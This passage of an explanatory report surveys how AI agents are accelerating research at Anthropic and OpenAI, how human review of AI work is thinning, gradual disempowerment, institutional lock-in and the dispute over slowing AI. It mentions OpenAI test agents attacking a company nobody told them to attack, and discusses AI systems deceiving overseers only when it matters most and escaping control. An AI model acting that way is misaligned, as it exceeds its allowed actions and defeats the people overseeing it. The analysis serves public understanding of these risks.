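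Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a sensible reason to keep the evidence from competitors but a weaker one to keep it from everyone, because a regulator or a committee of Congress could read the full report in private. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena it.

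### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic's computing power was growing all along, but the index rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so growth at a steady rate produces steady progress. If training compute had been tripling every year, it would have had to start growing ninefold a year to double the rate of progress by itself.

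Some researchers at other companies were not convinced. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay whose author works at OpenAI, mentions David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics. The sceptics complained of a lack of rigour, partly because of the redactions, and observed that Anthropic's spending on computing seemed to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding answers only part of the second objection. Agents also run on chips, so when Anthropic speeds up research by running many more agents, the speed-up still depends on spending more on computing.

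METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Part of the published evidence is that the scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Researchers also described a different way of working in interviews with METR, and one said that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". AI was mostly assisting researchers. METR heard that its autonomous contributions were still minor, but saw signs that they would soon matter more.

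Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but as Rodriguez summarises the argument, they can't explain why it lasted. The growth equation partly supports this. Suppose r is 1, l is 0.5 and research effort triples every year, and a single jump in effort doubles the pace of software progress. As the easier ideas run out, the pace falls to about 1.4 times the old one after a year. If it stayed at twice the old pace, that would suggest a cause that kept growing, as the use of AI did.

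But in this example the average over the year is still about 1.6, within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether an acceleration will last or is already fading, and they need the evidence that Anthropic removed to do so.

### What employees report

Employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them on average about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally.

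The polls and METR's estimate could both be right. If 55% of the work goes 12 times as fast and the other 45% doesn't speed up, the whole takes half as long. The remaining work might be waiting for experiments, deciding what to try next, or checking what the agents did. Making the agents even faster would then help little, because with 45% of the work unchanged, the company could never go more than 2.2 times as fast as it did at the start.

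There is also good reason to doubt the polls. In 2025 METR studied 16 experienced programmers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI tools for. The tasks took 19% longer with the tools, but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. The models of that time were far weaker, so the slowdown isn't evidence about Anthropic's agents in 2026. The programmers' misjudgement is more likely to persist, because it is a human error.

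METR (2026) had already made this criticism of Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found the conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way the company had framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic had ignored the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it could automate all of it, which is roughly what METR reported six months later.

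### Other readings of the test scores

Ord interprets the scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If that jump is treated separately, the remaining scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez accepts this as a fair point about the scores, but cites AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that they are only the part of the analysis that Anthropic left in, not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

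Shlegeris may be right, and METR writes that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But an outsider who sees only the public evidence has no strong reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.4. Both figures imply that progress sped up, by 90% if the figure is 1.9 and by 40% if it is 1.4.

The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. If it was catching up, its rate of progress from 2024 to 2025 was unusually low, which makes the later doubling less impressive. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

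The index covers only tasks that are easy to mark, so it may overstate the acceleration in messier work. It could also understate the acceleration. Scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, yet AI has begun to help solve famous open problems, so a test can miss progress once its hardest questions are too easy. METR also found signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, which an average over the whole year would understate.

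### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the company reaches when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August report, it updated the threshold and judged that its models had not reached it.

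METR did not entirely accept that judgement. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but most readers would have imagined a lower figure. KSL reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published along with the main assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

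The word "attributable" makes this harder to settle. If the pace in October was 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone contributed 0.72, a factor of about 1.7, which is below the threshold. At the same 80% share, the total would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. That is well within the range METR considers possible, so the available figures can't show whether Anthropic reached the threshold.

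In a filing for its stock-market listing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day it amended the filing again to announce that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that these statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, whereas the filing relies on the company's overall pace and on what it expects from future models.

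It makes sense to decide this in advance because better security takes months to build. If Anthropic waited for clear proof of a doubling, it would have to build that security while its research was already going twice as fast. But a company that decides based on its expectations gives outsiders little to check. Five days before the second amendment, McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood relative to its policy.

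### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI instead estimates how often its coding agents complete a research task without human help, and how long the task would have taken a person. According to its 18 November report, *Research acceleration*, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The figures behind these averages vary widely by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

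| Kind of work | Tasks that agents complete alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

Agents do best at monitoring and explaining, and worst at building things that other work depends on. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose half the tasks are monitoring, with 79% success, and half are serving code, with 25%, for an average of 52%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and make three quarters of the tasks monitoring, the average rises to about 66%, although the agents have not improved. If researchers instead gave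 better agents harder tasks, the average would understate real progress.

An agent with a 46% success rate is useful to someone who checks its work, but far too unreliable for long projects without checks. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and an uncorrected failure in any of them ruins it, it succeeds about 2% of the time. At the March rate, it would have succeeded 0.06% of the time. Doubling the success rate on single tasks makes the unsupervised project 32 times as likely to succeed, and doubling it again would bring the project's chance of success to around 65%. Autonomous research could therefore seem almost impossible until shortly before it became common. These estimates are too pessimistic because they leave out the agent's ability to notice its own mistakes.

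OpenAI's researchers already use the agents heavily. By October, each researcher was running 5.7 "agent-workdays" per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by an agent. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent use a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, up from a little over $600 in August. The top tenth used about $23,000 worth a day, and more than a tenth of researchers ran at least 16 agents at once.

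These figures measure OpenAI's inputs, and most of the figures on its output have similar weaknesses. The company had reported in September a record number of experiments per researcher. But the rise coincided with a larger supply of computing power as well as wider use of its agents, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Running more experiments also helps only if the experiments are good.

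One survey question gives a better estimate of the agents' value. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. A separate question about computing power had a median answer of 30% of the team's supply. These answers are still opinions, but the questions made people compare agents with something they know well. The estimate of 1.7 is in line with the 1.4 to 2 times that METR found in its survey of technical workers, and far below the factor of 12 from Anthropic's polls.

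### The "High" rating for self-improvement

On the day of its November report, OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model available outside the company that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement. The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. Under the 2025 version, a model rates High in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

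OpenAI tested something close to this definition by asking 28 researchers to choose between its newest internal model and a human mid-career engineer working with an AI model from 2024. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that all but one chose the newest model. This is convincing evidence of what the researchers prefer, but it doesn't necessarily mean they get more done with the model. They may prefer it because it is available at any hour and can take on dull tasks.

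A High rating thus covers AI that assists researchers. The next level, "Critical", requires fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be AI producing a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace lies somewhere between OpenAI's two levels, and a company could cross it while people still made every important decision.

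OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, but it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to deploy, and agents rarely did high-level planning.

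### Judgement and ideas

An agent that completes its tasks may still be poor at judging which tasks are worth doing. According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers considered themselves better than AI at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people must check closely before building on it. TechRadar adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

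This checking limits how much work agents can usefully do. If a researcher needs half an hour to review each eight-hour task, reviewing the work of 16 agents takes a whole working day. The researcher would be tempted to check less carefully, especially if the last fifty results had been fine. If they did, AI would in practice be leading the research without anyone having decided to let it.

AI may also be starting to contribute new research ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. Pretraining staff credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and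 safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. These recollections are weak evidence, because it is hard to say who thought of what in a long conversation. One researcher who thought he was still the better judge of ideas had no confidence that this would last.

### Whether the pace keeps rising

A single doubling of the pace is not yet a runaway process. If Anthropic continued at twice its old speed, it would make six years of progress in the next three. If its speed doubled again each year, to four and then eight times the old speed, it would make fourteen. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it sees a significant risk of still faster acceleration. It isn't confident about the bottlenecks because its view changed several times as it received more data.

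OpenAI's figures show less acceleration. Its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its in-house version of Epoch's index, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the field average includes OpenAI, which may already have been improving faster than average. Even so, OpenAI's agents are now in constant use, and if that were enough to double a company's progress, the difference would probably be larger.

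Progress can also speed up without AI doing any research. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. People invented that training method, and a new method like it makes scores rise faster for a time. This looks the same as the start of a feedback loop if you have only the scores.

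Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, but as he reads the data, the rate of progress has not kept rising. Cunningham and colleagues, using different figures, estimate that the loop has 0.56 of the strength needed for self-sustaining growth, so it would need to be only 1.8 times as strong. Both calculations date from September, before METR's assessment. The gap between them suggests how little anyone knows about the loop's strength, and Naam acknowledges that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

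Anthropic now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. This slightly slows the company's own loop by lengthening the generation time that limits growth in Ord's analysis. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training within about four months, so two weeks is a noticeable part of the interval between models. But older models can continue their research in the meantime, so the rule delays only the extra help the new model would have given.

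## Losing control gradually, without a takeover

A company that lets AI lead its research can still switch the agents off, but nobody can switch off an economy or a government. People influence these through their work, taxes, votes, purchases and attention. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this influence even if no AI system seizes power the way one does in AI 2027.

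Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People can punish institutions that don't, for example by voting out a government or buying from a competitor. Institutions also can't run without people, so they have to keep people alive, educated and more or less willing to cooperate. No large institution has ever run without human work, so nobody knows how much of its good behaviour depends on that need. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in most kinds of work, institutions will no longer need them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect votes and purchases to lose much of their influence as well. They think people could end up unable to secure even food and shelter, without anyone intending it.

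### From taxing wages to taxing AI firms

Suppose a country has 10 million workers who earn $50,000 each, and its government taxes wages at 30% and company profits at 25%. AI then takes over most of the work. Wages fall by 80%, while profits grow fivefold and go almost entirely to AI firms.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| Company profits | $200 billion | $1,000 billion |
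| Tax on wages | $150 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax on profits | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Total revenue | $200 billion | $280 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 11% |

The government is 40% richer and could treat its citizens better than before, but it depends on them much less.

People lose economic influence both as workers and as customers. Workers whom machines can replace have little bargaining power. Firms also make what people with money want to buy, and wages have fallen from 71% of the country's income to 9%, so building ordinary homes has become less profitable and building power stations for data centres more profitable. People might still live better than before if most goods became very cheap. But the supply of land and electricity can't grow as fast as the supply of software, and AI firms could outbid households for both.

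The government also comes to depend less on workers' taxes and more on those of AI firms. Previously, if a tenth of workers had stopped working, it would have lost $15 billion, or 7.5% of its revenue. Now it would lose $3 billion, about 1%. If three AI firms pay $70 billion each, any one of them can threaten to move abroad and take a quarter of the budget with it. Schools also become a worse investment for the treasury. A 5% rise in wages from better schools used to bring in $7.5 billion a year in tax, and now it brings in $1.5 billion.

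Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with "rentier states", which live on income from oil or another resource instead of taxing their people. These states can use that income to buy support with subsidies and pay a large police force. The evidence that oil makes governments less democratic is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001, using data from 113 countries, that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic.

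Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country with strong institutions may be able to keep them. But Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund, spends a small part of the fund each year, and pays for most of its budget by taxing the rest of the economy. Unlike the country in the example, it still needs its workers' taxes.

Oil states still need soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. A government with AI clerks and armed robots would not depend on such people, so its citizens could be in a weaker position than those of an oil state.

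Culture is harder to measure. Until recently, only people could write songs, teach children and pass on ideas, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, talk and persuade, so harmful ideas could spread without relying on healthy people to pass them on. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical essay, accepts this point. In the example, AI firms might supply most of the country's news and much of its companionship. Their products could come to favour low taxes on AI without anyone ordering it, because products that made people comfortable with AI might sell better.

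People usually use one of these systems to correct another. Voters make the government restrain companies, and journalists expose the government. People can't do this if all three systems weaken together. In the example, this happens through legal steps, none of which looks like a seizure of power. The AI firms want cheap electricity, and the government agrees because it can't afford to lose a quarter of its budget. Households then pay more for electricity and have less to spend on other things, so firms have even less reason to serve them. People who object have less money for a campaign and have to reach the public through the AI firms' own news services.

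*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The assumption is doubtful if wages fall by four fifths, because people would probably strike, riot or vote for bans, and this could interrupt progress as long as the economy still needed many of them. The scenario is more plausible if the change is slow, or if government payments replace the lost wages, because people would then have little reason to revolt until the economy no longer needed them.

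### How delegation spreads

Companies can gradually hand control to AI through decisions that each make financial sense, without anyone choosing the overall result. Suppose competing insurers use AI to settle claims, and having a person check each decision costs $10. One decision in a hundred is wrong, and a wrong decision costs the insurer $500 and the customer $1,000. A check that catches every error therefore saves the two of them an average of $15 per claim, but only $5 of that goes to the insurer. An insurer that stops checking comes out $5 ahead per claim and can undercut its competitors, who have to copy it or lose customers. In the end the insurers may have the same market shares as before, but nobody checks the claims.

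A law could restore the checks by making insurers pay for their customers' losses, as long as somebody could find the errors. But if the AI improves until only one decision in 200 is wrong, a check is worth $7.50, less than it costs. Dropping the checks is then reasonable for everyone if each claim is considered separately. The loss comes only later, when the AI develops a fault that affects thousands of claims and the insurers no longer employ anyone who could notice it or take over the work.

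Software development provides some of the best data on how checking falls behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The average active developer's monthly number more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active, but the number of reviewers grew only by half.

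The company mostly made up the difference with automated reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The table uses these percentages to show roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
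| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | about 150 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 100 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

None of this shows that the code got worse. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so some of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary. But engineers reverse a change only if they notice a fault, and He and colleagues could not measure hidden defects or how hard the code would be to maintain. The figures also don't show that AI doubled productivity. Developers chose when to start using it, and comparing them with colleagues in the same months gives a gain of 1.46 times. Pull requests are also only a proxy for useful work, and a company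 with unlimited AI budgets is not typical. Its managers had lost sight of some of the code, but they still had control of it because they could have hired more reviewers or slowed the developers down.

At the company, a developer's AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other changes in the same month, so reviewers do not seem to have singled out AI's work for less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports something similar for a sample of 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. People reviewed pull requests made with AI less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active users account for it. Among "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per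 line on every type of change, including those made without AI.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, get even less review. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

### The plan to automate AI research

AI companies intend to delegate much more than coding to AI. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that automating AI research means planning for less human oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic hope to run far more AI systems doing research than people could monitor. Staff would mostly read AI-written reports on experiments run by other AI systems, and the reports would arrive faster than they could read them. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months,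 so it started at no more than 1%.

The companies acknowledge that they are moving in this direction. Anthropic writes that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". OpenAI justifies the move by saying that automated research will produce models that "directly enhance human welfare". Both also acknowledge risks, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. OpenAI increasingly relies on AI monitors to oversee so many agents, and it expanded this monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face.

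The promised benefits are a reason to automate research, but they don't answer Piper's objection that nobody will be able to check it. AI monitors are a better answer if they are more trustworthy than the systems they watch, but somebody has to check that too. Piper goes too far, though, if she means that people can oversee only what they read in full. If 10% of a laboratory's reports were false and staff thoroughly checked 50 at random, they would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. If only one report in a thousand were false, the chance would be about 5%. Random checks can expose widespread deception, but they would probably miss a system that deceived people only on the few occasions when it mattered most.

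### Whether people would keep enough power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and receive the profits, and governments could tax AI heavily. The example supports the financial part of this argument. The workers have lost $280 billion a year in take-home pay, and the old public services cost $200 billion. The remaining tax on wages brings in $30 billion, so the government needs another $450 billion to cover both, which a 45% tax on profits would raise.

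It is less clear whether the workers could make the government collect this tax if the AI firms threatened to leave. Most people own few shares, and shares in today's companies don't guarantee a stake in the companies that replace them. The essay predicts that power will become concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials. Its guess is that such concentration, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that does what its makers want. It might not matter much to a worker in the example whether they lost power to a few people or to machines.

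Citizens would also still be able to vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. Enslaved people did indispensable work and had almost no power. Being needed is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for influence, which weakens the simplest version of the argument. But pensioners vote alongside millions of workers whom the government does need, and no democracy has yet had to keep its elections honest while needing the work of hardly any of its voters.

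Another objection is that obedient AI would defend its users' interests. If a policy was about to take power away from a president or the head of an AI company, a truthful assistant would warn them. Only a few dozen people in a few countries would have to agree on a response, and AI could help them negotiate. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply from Kulveit and colleagues' side, answers that companies and states would also have AI representatives, and theirs would be stronger. Today a large company relies on human thinking, so a clever citizen can sometimes outwit it in court. A citizen with a cheap assistant would have less chance against the best system available for purchase. A company's AI systems could also share information and act together much more easily than the assistants of millions of citizens with different aims.

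The reply still recommends personal assistants, but argues that people would also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. It acknowledges that nobody knows how much a difference in AI ability affects the outcome of a negotiation. Its argument is also more convincing for ordinary citizens than for presidents and company heads, who would command the strongest systems themselves.

Even powerful people might not want a truthful assistant. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the opposing case as strong as possible by imagining about 20 leading AI companies whose customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some people would insist on the truth, but they would use AI less and found fewer companies, so their share of the economy would shrink. The paper finds this argument more convincing than expected.

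The essay also argues that institutions could adapt, because a gradual process leaves time to study each problem as it appears and AI could help solve it. It concludes that much of the work could wait. This is a good argument if the warning signs appear while people still have some leverage. In the example, however, revenue rises throughout, so the finance ministry would see no sign of trouble in its budget. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to measure human influence directly, for instance by tracking how much of the economy AI systems run.

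Handing decisions to AI might also be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, and the essay suggests that not letting well-aligned AI govern in their place could be a grave mistake. Whether this is worth trying depends on how likely people are to misjudge the AI and whether they could take the decisions back if they did.

### Why a mistaken handover might last

Human institutions seldom keep their founders' aims for long. Leaders die, successors read the rules differently, and rivals overthrow them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), an essay on Forethought's website, that artificial general intelligence could remove all these causes of change. Engineers can copy an AI exactly, so it need not die or hand over to a successor with different views. Besides a written constitution, founders could leave an AI that understood what they meant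 and have the institution consult it in every dispute. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

Keeping several copies of the institution's goals makes such long periods possible. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage in any year, and the institution repairs damaged copies every year to match the majority. A single copy would last 100 years on average. With three copies, a majority would be damaged in the same year about once in 3,400 years, and with nine copies about once in 80 million years. This works only if the copies fail independently. It would also preserve any mistake in the original goals.

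The argument depends on two large assumptions: that engineers can give an AI the goals they intend, and that no outside power is strong enough to destroy the institution. It also covers only what is technically possible, not whether anyone would build such an institution.

Gradual disempowerment, in which institutions drift away from what people want, could lead to lock-in if the drift went far enough, even though the two seem like opposites. Suppose that, to reassure investors, the government in the example writes the 25% tax on profits into the constitution, forbids any change without the AI firms' consent, and puts AI systems in charge of enforcing this. Thirty years later, most citizens want a 45% tax. In a state run by people, judges might reinterpret the clause, officials might ignore it, or soldiers might refuse to shoot at crowds protesting in the capital. AI judges, officials and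 police that faithfully carried out their original instructions would do none of these things, so the mistake could become permanent without any of them being disloyal.

Founders could use the same methods to protect something good, such as the right to vote. They could also make very little permanent, perhaps only a rule that citizens may review the whole arrangement every twenty years. The law would then still allow corrections, but after AI had run the tax office for several decades, few citizens might understand the office well enough to know what to change.

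## Should AI be allowed to develop freely? The dispute of 2023 to 2026

Many people want governments to limit AI development before these changes happen, because some may be hard to undo. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. By the autumn of 2026 the head of Anthropic was asking the industry to slow down, and the US president was refusing.

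Opponents of restraint disagree about what AI is for. A few expect it to replace people and think that would be good or natural. Far more have no wish for AI to replace people, and believe that fast progress will serve people better than caution, or that a country that slows down will lose to a rival.

### AI as humanity's successor

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the replacement of humans by machines. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. People already pass on much of what matters to them through culture instead of genes, and he thought machines would soon be able to carry on that culture without human bodies. People would enjoy the machines' work for a while and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything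 about people, perhaps even how individual minds worked.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), took up the idea in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". He said that people should not resist succession but "embrace and prepare for it". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable:

1. No organisation decides for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
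2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. The last step of his argument is convincing when applied to species, since chimpanzees have no say in what happens to their forests, but less so within a society, where the cleverest people seldom govern. People could change the situation described in the first step. They phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer through a treaty that every country eventually joined, without needing a world government.

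Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good. Nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences. If they can't, nobody in a galaxy full of machines would be better off, and nobody would be there to experience Moravec's perfect records of humanity. Most people would also refuse to be replaced if asked.

A defender of succession can reply that no generation can choose its great-grandchildren's values, and that preferring a human to an equally conscious machine is mere prejudice. This is a good reason to treat such machines well, but not to let people die out, because parents don't have to disappear for their children to flourish. The reply also doesn't support developing AI without limits. Anyone who hopes for worthy successors should care a great deal about what they are like, and a company in a hurry is less likely to get that right. Sutton himself agreed in the interview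 that it matters whether such a change is voluntary or imposed.

### Faster technology as the better protection

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, wants AI to serve people. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he described AI as computer code that people own and control, with no wishes of its own. His *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) says that slowing AI at all will cause deaths, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

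Andreessen also expects regulation to concentrate power. He compares the campaign for AI rules with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from selling illegal drink. In his comparison, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are large companies that want rules smaller competitors can't afford to follow. He would let the large companies build as fast as they can, but without protection from competition by start-ups or free, open-source AI.

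Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement with similar politics. The physicist Guillaume Verdon and others started it in 2022. They see economic growth as a continuation of life's tendency to capture more and more energy. In some of their early writing, they professed no special loyalty to biological life, which is closer to Sutton's view. Their political arguments, though, are about prosperity and the danger of a few institutions controlling AI.

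The weakest part of Andreessen's argument is the claim that AI is safe because it has no wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, whether or not they wanted anything. An accelerationist can answer that the attack did little lasting harm, and that engineers make technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. That method works well for mistakes that people notice and survive. It made aviation safer, but with compulsory inspections and public accident investigations, and each crash left almost all of humanity alive to learn from it.

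The worry about concentrated power is more serious. A licensing system for advanced AI would give whoever issued the licences a great deal of influence. But free development doesn't reliably spread power, since only a few companies can afford the chips for the best models. One remedy is to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run it. Willison (2026) describes an open letter in favour of such models that Anthropic did not sign, though the company says it has never advocated banning them. Publishing the weights spreads power, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies.

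Whether a rule protects large companies depends on how the government writes it. OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its agents adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A start-up might not be able to afford that if a rule required it, but a rule that applied only to companies training the very largest models would cost most start-ups nothing.

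### The fear of losing to a rival

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by stating that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. The plan removes regulations that might slow companies down, but it also promises that AI will complement Americans' work instead of replacing it, and includes testing the most advanced systems for threats to national security. In September 2026 Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

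A country gains nothing from winning the AI race if it can't control what it has built. If American companies produced a superintelligence that escaped their control, the US would have no more power over it than China would. A country with a lead can also give up some of it to be more careful. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough for worries about China to be manageable, as he explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

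The reply is that a lead provides little extra time. Suppose the US is nine months ahead and halves its pace while China continues at full speed. After a year, the US has made six months of progress and China twelve. American researchers have gained six months for safety work, but the US lead has shrunk from nine months to three. Under these assumptions, they could gain at most nine months without falling behind. The lead is also hard to measure, and a rival could erase it overnight by stealing a model.

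The example assumes that nothing else holds China back. If China had too few chips or could no longer copy American methods, the same lead would give the US more time. Opponents of a slowdown are right that the US can't slow down alone for as long as it likes, but the race argument doesn't rule out a limited slowdown.

### What the advocates of restraint want

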